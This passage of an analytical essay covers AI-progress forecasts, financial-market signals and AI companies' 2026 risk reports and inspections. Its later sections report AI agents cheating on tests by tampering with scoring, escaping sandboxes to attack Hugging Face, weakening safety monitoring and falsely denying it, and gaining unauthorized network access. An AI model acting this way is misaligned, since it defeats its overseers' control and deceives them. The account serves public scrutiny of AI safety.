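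Bouchard's original complaint was that presenting the "slow" scenario as the minimum would push up people's expectations. Even that scenario had AI doing about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs by 2030, and household robots loading dishwashers. The institute mostly rejected this complaint. One of the report's authors replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived, and that other questions covered a wider range of possibilities.

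Wording can have large effects. Bouchard cited an earlier survey in which the institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events for comparison. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about such risks or about probabilities.

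### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, revises its forecasts more openly than most. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In December 2025 it postponed its model's date for the full automation of coding by several years, and its update for the second quarter of 2026 moved the date slightly earlier. That update also lowered the probability of an extremely fast acceleration after full automation, because the group had previously left out the time it takes to train new models on improved software.

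A simplified version of its method shows why the dates move so easily. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the extra speed was doubling every five months. He guessed that a company would reach an "automated coder", AI that it would rather keep than its human programmers, when AI made coding 20 times as fast. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, so

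time needed = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months.

But nobody knows the present speed-up very accurately. METR's second trial gave estimates equivalent to about 1.04 and 1.22 times, which METR thought too low, while responses to an Anthropic staff survey averaged 4 times. Starting from 1.04 would give 44 months and starting from 4 would give 13, so a forecaster could move the date by two and a half years by changing this number alone.

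Kokotajlo was impressed that two other methods, based on company revenue and METR's time horizons, gave nearly the same date. That is some reassurance, but he chose the inputs to all three, so their errors may be correlated. (The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.)

The project also grades *AI 2027* against events. By mid-2026 it judged that progress was at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario's largest quantitative error was in its forecast of public attention to AI. China had also apparently not consolidated its AI companies' work as the scenario had described.

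The update forecasts what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. The group had never made clear whether it was forecasting this or what would actually happen, and its members had assumed different things. The change makes the forecast clearer but harder to grade, because if governments restrict AI development, critics and supporters could argue about whether a missed date counts against it.

### Who came closest

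In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only company leaders had been too optimistic, though not by much, since the progress they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. The conclusion supports Todd's argument from March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also judged that his own forecasts had been too slow.

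Company leaders have a commercial reason to promise fast progress and also see unreleased models. Their good record over 18 months doesn't show whether the commercial motive or the early access explains their forecasts, or whether they would notice if progress slowed.

Not everyone has erred in the direction Todd describes. In December 2024, the blogger behind Planned Obsolescence made predictions for the end of 2025, using a survey whose overall results appear in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The blogger's predictions were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. Anyone correcting for past underestimates should therefore check which measures they underestimated.

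AI models may soon do much of this forecasting. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models still could not compete with the best people. He revised that view in August 2026, and his *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that AI agents had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on one benchmark. In September the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which AI models continually forecast catastrophic risks. For comparison, its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that human experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

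AI models' forecasts are cheap enough to make it practical to ask thousands of questions and find errors sooner. But the models' reputation is based on ordinary questions that resolve quickly. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that it is still unclear how well they handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The sceptics and the worried experts of 2023 also needed answers to conditional questions, about how much a discovery by 2030 should change anyone's estimate of the risk by 2100.

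## Stock and bond markets as judges of AI capability

Investors also forecast AI progress, and they stake money on their forecasts. If most of them sincerely underrate a company, anyone who knows better can buy its shares cheaply, which pushes the price up. A few well-informed people can therefore correct a price without persuading everyone else. Investors have sometimes revised their beliefs about AI within days, but it is often hard to tell from a price which belief they revised, and there are good reasons to expect prices to fail to reflect the largest risks.

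### The DeepSeek sell-off

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's. DeepSeek said that training had cost about $6 million. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, fell 17%. According to Insurance Journal, the company lost a record $589 billion in market value. Shares in power companies such as Vistra also fell, because investors had expected data centers to buy their electricity.

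Investors had believed that the best AI would need ever more chips. If DeepSeek, a start-up, could match the leaders for $6 million, the big technology companies might stop buying so many chips. Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, reports that analysts disagreed almost at once. Most thought DeepSeek's true costs were far higher, and several argued that cheaper AI would increase the demand for chips. If each task needs only a tenth as much computing, demand for chips falls by 90% if people run the same number of tasks, but doubles if they run twenty times as many.

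Nvidia's shares regained some of the loss the next day and most of it by 21 February. A year after the sell-off, they were 58% above their post-fall price, so someone who had bought just before the 17% fall was about 31% ahead (0.83 × 1.58 ≈ 1.31). Forecasts of spending on data centers and other equipment had also risen, and analysts expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to spend about $475 billion in 2026.

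Investors were right that developers could train good models more cheaply than most people had assumed. Developers had made such gains before, for instance by balancing model size and data better after 2022. But investors were wrong, at least over the following year, to fear that this would reduce demand for chips. *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that investors had pictured one huge training run followed by cheap use, whereas teaching a trained model to reason also takes a great deal of computing. Huang sells the chips, so he had reason to say this whether or not it was true, but his customers did keep buying them.

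Nvidia's price on 27 January may have been reasonable even though it later rose. Suppose the company was worth $100 a share if demand kept growing and $50 if cheap models cut it. Investors who had ignored the second possibility and now gave it a 34% chance would lower the price to $83, a fall of 17%. That estimate could be reasonable even if demand then kept growing. The rebound does suggest that many investors soon thought they had overreacted, and the week between R1's release and the fall is evidence against the view that prices reflect public information immediately. Investors may have needed that long to understand R1, or they may have sold mainly because others were selling, as in an information cascade.

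The fall was probably an overreaction to a real discovery. But the record a year later is weaker evidence than it looks, because the $475 billion shows only that four companies still believed in buying chips, not that the chips will pay for themselves.

The episode also shows why share prices are a poor measure of AI capability. R1 showed that AI could do more for a given amount of money, yet it lowered the price of the leading AI stock. Share prices depend on who will make the profits, and a technology can improve quickly while competition keeps those profits small.

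### How interest rates might reveal beliefs about AI

Three economists proposed looking at interest rates instead, because a boom or a catastrophe would affect everyone who saves. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after subtracting inflation. With the risk of extinction written separately, it is

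r = time preference + annual risk of extinction + g × (consumption growth).

Time preference is how much people prefer having something now to having it a year later. The number g measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If g is 1, a person who consumes 1% more values an extra dollar about 1% less.

People who expect to become much richer have little reason to save, and people who expect to die soon have even less. In both cases, borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract lenders. The three examples below assume a time preference of 1% and g = 1.

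| What savers expect | Annual risk of extinction | Consumption growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| An AI boom | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| An AI catastrophe | 3% | 1% | 5% |

An observer cannot tell from a rate of 5% whether savers expect the boom or the catastrophe. Chow and colleagues consider a much larger boom, in which growth of 30% a year would raise the rate to 31%.

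In a January 2023 post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly mistaken. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) accepted the first explanation and cited low rates as evidence for its forecast. This reasoning can become circular if investors also rely on published forecasts, because forecasters and investors then treat each other's opinions as independent confirmation.

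Some evidence supports the formula. Chow and colleagues studied inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada and found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. None of these countries has ever grown at close to 30% a year, so the evidence covers only the low end of the growth rates that matter.

Low rates also say little about moderate probabilities. Suppose savers see a 10% chance that, within 30 years, either extinction or enormous wealth will make the repayment on a bond almost worthless to them. A 30-year bond then loses about 10% of its value. Spread over 30 years, that adds only

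−ln(0.9) / 30 ≈ 0.35 percentage points

to the annual rate. The median expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, which by the same arithmetic would add less than a tenth of a point. Inflation, wars and government borrowing regularly move long-term rates by more than that.

Some kinds of boom might not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept a version of this point. If AI creates new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable to them however rich they become, so they will keep saving. Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people who fear a bad outcome save more.

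### What happened to bond yields when companies released models

If investors take transformative AI seriously, bond yields should move when investors learn something about it. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until repayment, so the yield falls when the price rises. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested whether US government bond yields moved around the release of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The first version covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and a July 2026 revision covered 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025.

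The formula predicts that exciting AI news will raise yields, but yields fell. The average drop exceeded 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks. Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner, and barely moved around the other 13.

To test whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi compared the yield changes around the releases with those around 5,000 sets of random dates. They measured each change from 15 trading days before the date to 15 days after. After adjusting for the number of different bonds tested, they found that chance would produce a result as extreme as the real one about 4% of the time, or about 13% with 30 days on each side. The results were stronger for the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward, with probabilities of 0.7% and 4%.

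Taken literally, the standard theory implies that each release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points, so investors would have had to start with an annual probability of at least 2.93%, or about 59% over 30 years. Bond traders are unlikely to have believed this in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also find the figures surprisingly large and discuss other explanations.

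The people who buy safe bonds may not be the people who gain from AI. The economist Caleb Maresca built a model in which AI moves wealth towards the owners of risky investments. The safe interest rate then falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), models households whose wealth determines how much AI labour they will control. In that model, the expectation of transformative AI raises rates substantially. Both sets of assumptions seem reasonable, so we can learn little from the direction of a yield unless we know which model is right.

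Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron suggest another reading in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth would help the US government pay its debts, so good news about AI could make its bonds safer and lower their yields. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring against a US default around the releases, which counts somewhat against this reading.

The choice of models also matters. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added many more "open" models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47 releases.

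| Releases | Number | Change in 30-year yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 24 | −0.13 to −0.18 |
| Open | 23 | +0.11 to +0.15 |
| All | 47 | About zero |

Open and closed models use similar technology, so a simple belief about AI capability would not explain why yields moved in opposite directions. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or expect more firms to borrow to use these models, but Björkegren does not claim to know the reason. The study also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought Metaculus forecasts forward and those that pushed them back, the distinction that mattered most to Andrews and Farboodi.

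These samples provide less independent evidence than their size suggests. A window of 30 trading days on each side of a release is 61 days long, so 30 separate windows would take 1,830 trading days, or more than seven years, but the 30 releases came within 38 months. Most days therefore fall into several windows, and one piece of unrelated news can affect the results for several releases. Both studies use regressions to separate the overlapping effects, but this assumes that the effects simply add together. Dropping any one release left Andrews and Farboodi's results much the same, but dropping two or three could make them statistically insignificant.

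The studies provide fairly good evidence that yields fell around releases of leading closed models, but weaker evidence that AI news caused the fall, since other news could have arrived at the same times. They can't show whether investors expect a boom, a catastrophe or just a change in who gets rich. More releases will help with the first two questions, but answering the third will require a better theory.

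A rise in interest rates would not settle the question either. In March 2026, on the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth. By November, government bond yields in several rich countries were close to their highest in two decades. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes this to energy prices, resilient growth and worries about government debt, among other things. It adds that AI investment may be pushing up real rates by increasing the demand for capital. That pressure comes from what companies are spending now, and would exist even if all of that money turned out to be wasted.

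### The sell-offs of 2026

Share prices moved much more than bond yields. In early February 2026, Anthropic released tools for lawyers and financial researchers, and shares in companies serving those industries fell sharply. *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) describes how the selling spread. Shares in software companies and video-game makers had already fallen. Insurance brokers fell after news of a program tied to OpenAI, and wealth managers after news of one from a little-known start-up. Logistics companies fell when a small firm that had once been in the karaoke business, and whose sales were below $2 million a quarter, put out a press release.

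Shares in the companies spending most on AI were falling at the same time. Microsoft and Amazon had each lost more than 16% since 28 January, partly because investors doubted that the spending would pay off soon. By then, forecasts of 2026 spending by the four largest spenders had passed $600 billion. An investment manager at Nomura said that investors were contradicting themselves, because AI could not both destroy whole industries and fail to make money.

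AI could ruin software firms without enriching its developers, because competition between AI companies might keep their prices low and give customers most of the benefit. The apparent contradiction is therefore weak evidence that investors were irrational. Their reaction to the karaoke company's press release is better evidence, since the release probably taught them little about the future of logistics. Investors seem to have been selling whatever an AI product might threaten, without waiting to find out whether the product worked.

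A larger fall came in November, when companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week and then recovered part of it, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of England's report, published the following week on 26 November, described "repeated swings" in what investors expected AI companies to earn. Some hedge funds had made the falls worse by selling to reduce their debts. The European Central Bank had also named high AI valuations as a risk, as EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026) reported on 18 November.

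The Bank of England was mainly worried about how companies were paying for the AI boom. It estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion. It called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

Circular financing can mislead honest investors. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and the AI company reports $10 billion in new funding. An investor may take these as two independent signs of demand, but both come from one decision by the chip maker, so investors who rely on either number will make correlated errors. The problem is worse when outsiders cannot trace the money.

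Trading software may be another source of correlated error. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) notes that several international bodies have warned that AI systems at different institutions could behave alike. If many funds ask similar models what a new product means for insurance brokers, the matching answers will look more reliable than they are.

A stock market correction can itself do damage. Nobody lost a job or a pension when researchers found the error in the 2020 scaling law. But if investors decide that they have overvalued AI, companies that borrowed against future profits may default, and funds that lose money on shares may also have to sell government bonds. The Bank of England warned that stress in one part of the financial system was increasingly likely to spread to others. A central bank that sees a bubble therefore has reason to hope for a slow correction, even though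 people would then hold false beliefs for longer.

### Why prices may miss a catastrophe

All of these corrections concerned profits. A trader who had correctly predicted Nvidia's recovery could have become rich by buying its shares, but nobody can collect on a correct prediction of human extinction. In their theory, Andrews and Farboodi assign no value to payments after extinction, since nobody will be alive to spend them.

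Someone who expects either a boom or a catastrophe can partly get round the problem by betting that long-term interest rates will rise before it happens. A bond that pays $1,000 in 30 years costs about $552 when the rate is 2%, but only $231 when it is 5%. A trader who borrows such bonds, sells them at the higher price and buys them back at the lower one makes $321 on each. The bet is useful only if other investors come to expect the same thing while there is still time to spend the money, so it doesn't help a trader who expects a catastrophe to take everyone by surprise.

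Even if prices did reflect the risk of extinction, they would not favour careful companies. If one of two equally profitable AI companies had a 5% chance of causing extinction and the other had none, the risk would lower both share prices by about 5%, because extinction would make both companies' shares worthless. Investors would therefore have no financial reason to prefer the safe company.

(Andrews and Farboodi put this principle to good use. Extinction would destroy the value of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds alike, so a change in its probability should leave the ratio of their prices the same. For longer-term bonds the ratio did change around model releases. Changing fears of extinction, or hopes of unlimited abundance, therefore can't be the whole explanation for the fall in yields.)

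Smaller disasters would leave investors alive, but a company's shareholders would bear only part of the cost. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, as much as the whole company is worth. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so their expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. A perfectly informed investor would therefore mark the shares down by just 1%, and this accurate share price would reflect only $1 billion of the $100 billion in expected damage.

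High share prices can also affect AI risk by making it easier for companies to raise money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition between AI developers. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the chance of disaster.

Finally, betting against a boom is expensive, even for someone who is right about it. The usual method is to borrow shares, sell them, and buy them back later, ideally for less. Someone who did this with $100 of Nvidia shares just after the DeepSeek sell-off would have needed $158 to buy them back a year later. Such losses have no limit, because there is no limit to how high a price can go, and lenders may demand more security as it rises. A sceptic with a correct view of AI's long-run profits could easily run out of money first. Many sceptics therefore stay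 out, and the price then mostly reflects the opinions of people optimistic enough to buy.

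## Two AI companies' estimates of their own risk in 2026

Investors have little financial reason to work out whether an AI company might cause a catastrophe, so the public depends heavily on the companies' own estimates. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had to revise theirs. OpenAI learned from an accident that its test environments could not contain its models. Anthropic allowed an inspection by METR, the nonprofit that ran the productivity trials. METR's inspectors questioned Anthropic's reasons for thinking its models were safe, and found that the company's research was speeding up more than it had told the public.

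### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. About 1,200 AI agents worked in separate sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate them, but the agents communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what METR and another AI safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, found when they investigated in August. The attack grew out of cheating. On 8 July an agent that had found no legitimate way to solve its task posted the first message. More than 50 others posted within a few hours, and together they soon found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate,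 because they shared a mistaken belief, drawn from a paper about the test, that the scoring program would fail obvious cheats.

OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal the solutions, according to The Decoder. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that this was only one motive. The most common was to learn how the scoring program worked in order to trick it. Hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent from tampering with its score.

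OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. Its sandboxes had therefore been failing for about two months before the failure harmed another company. Flaws in a sandbox don't show until something inside tries to get out, and older models had probably lacked the skill or persistence to try. An unreleased model, which the investigators called the "highly-persistent internal model", carried out most of the attack. A long record without escapes was weak evidence of how well the sandboxes would contain a model like that.

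### Why OpenAI paused twice

On 18 August OpenAI announced stronger isolation and tighter limits on network access and permissions across its research systems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Axios reported that the pause would last two weeks.

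In September another research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The September failure seems to have done much less harm than the July attack, yet OpenAI's response was broader.

A small failure after a repair can be more alarming than a large one before it. Suppose that after the August changes a manager was 90% sure that the new isolation worked. Suppose also that working isolation has a 1% chance of failing within a month, and faulty isolation a 50% chance. Once a failure occurs, the probability that the isolation works is

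(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 15%.

In July OpenAI could blame arrangements it was about to replace, but in September it had to doubt the new arrangements and the judgment of the people who had approved them.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Teams must write safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe, and pass a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before its release. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually try to defeat the containment. This last change is the most useful for correcting errors, because the models look for leaks before an accident reveals them. But the containment would still appear secure if it had a weakness that none of OpenAI's models found.

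OpenAI has learned more from the incidents about its sandboxes than about its models. On 20 October, according to ABC News, the company described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers.

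### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment risk

Anthropic began publishing estimates of the risk from its own models before any comparable accident had occurred. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that misaligned models would help cause a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

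In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". Its *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating by arguing that the company's models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that Anthropic was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that safeguards would probably prevent some of the possible harm.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had read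 the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

It may seem not to matter why two parties agree that a risk is low. These invented numbers show why it does.

| Probability | Company | Inspector |
|---|---|---|
| The model is severely misaligned | 2% | 20% |
| It could then cause a catastrophe | 10% | 0.2% |
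| The safeguards would fail | 10% | 50% |
| All three | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The company and the inspector agree exactly on the total. If a more capable model raised the second probability to 50% for both, the company's total would rise to 0.1% and the inspector's to 5%, fifty times the company's. A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capability may therefore not hold for the next model.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier Anthropic report about the danger of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had called the risk very low, partly because of a staff survey. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the company's evidence alone, but agreed because of evidence that arrived later, including its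 own tests of the model.

METR agrees with Anthropic about capability, but their assessments aren't fully independent because both rely on similar kinds of test. In its August report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed.

### How fast Anthropic was improving its models

If limited capability is the main reason for thinking the risk is low, it matters how quickly capability is growing. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, trying to estimate this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, hiring and the use of AI.

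Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
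| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The range is wide, and Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it is.

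METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

Outsiders could hardly have found this from the models Anthropic sold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at the release of Anthropic's Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models, which METR could date by when most employees got access, made that reading much less plausible.

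The inspection corrected the inspectors' own expectations as well as the company's. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report. The largest underestimates seem to have come from people outside the company who had treated its warnings with some suspicion.

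In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this can be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment.

Suppose half of all progress used to come from growing compute and half from better methods. If compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a threefold rate needs 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra estimates that doubling progress takes roughly 4 to 9 times as much labour, and perhaps 10 times by now, because the easiest ideas are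 found first.

That is close to 12, but the match only weakly supports either figure. In METR's first productivity trial, developers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### Anthropic's threshold of two

Twice the old rate matters because Anthropic had made it part of its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause.

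Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. It thought the true overall figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

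METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November with the main assessment, agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed it.

Anthropic had said in a securities filing a few days earlier that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It expressly did not rely on what it had observed from current models, so it conceded nothing about July in the announcement. The timing is consistent with METR's report having prompted the change, but Anthropic was already close to saying the same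 thing. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

### Access and publication rights

Anthropic could redact anything in METR's November report that was not already public. METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and an analysis of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers it significant that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the coming year, but readers cannot check the analysis behind that finding.

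Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing exactly how a company doubled its pace could help competitors do the same, which would make the danger worse. But the redactions also suit Anthropic commercially, and they remove the details another researcher would need to find a mistake. METR says some of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders needed only a published figure to find the faulty curve fit in the Chinchilla study, but most of METR's evidence isn't available even in that form.

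OpenAI restricted what METR's August investigators could ask, and Anthropic restricted what METR's November inspectors could publish.

| Inspection | Access | Company's powers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from one week | Agree the scope in advance; redact |
| Anthropic, review of October | The internal risk report only | Veto or redact; it did neither |
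| Anthropic, August to October | Eleven weeks with internal data and staff | Decline requests; redact |
| Anthropic, new terms from October | Employee-like access for six METR staff | Require narrow redactions; no veto |
| OpenAI, new terms from November | Agreed scopes for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire | Redact confidential information; request delays |

In August, METR could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intruding agents had got, or whether the planned repairs were adequate. According to METR's notice, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the unauthorized boards from May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems were also out of scope. On the questions within scope, OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those noted in the report.

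METR and Redwood also spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, as it stood on or before 21 July, and found vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. How a company divides its computing is a simple factual question, and an inspector could probably answer it more reliably than the question of acceleration.

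Anthropic compares its new arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the bank. The comparison is too favorable, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR is open about much of this. It takes no payment for these assessments, but it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions.

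Even honest inspectors will tend to share a company's mistakes if they share its friends, methods and assumptions. METR's presence at both companies adds to this problem, since any blind spot it has would affect both. OpenAI's choice of four assessors should help a little, if they don't all use the same methods.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic difficulty that an auditor needs a definite claim and an accepted way to test it. Companies do not yet make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. An auditor can therefore say with confidence that a company miscounted a survey, but can offer only an informed opinion on whether its models are safe.

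Preparing material for an inspector can still help a company find incidents it missed. Anthropic had its own containment failures, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

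### Did the companies believe what they said?

At first, OpenAI probably sincerely believed that its sandboxes were secure. The company had nothing to gain from leaky ones, and by its own account agents reached some of its research computers on 19 July. It is less clear whether the mistake was still sincere by July. That depends on whether staff saw the unauthorized boards in May and understood what they meant. METR could not investigate this because it was out of scope.

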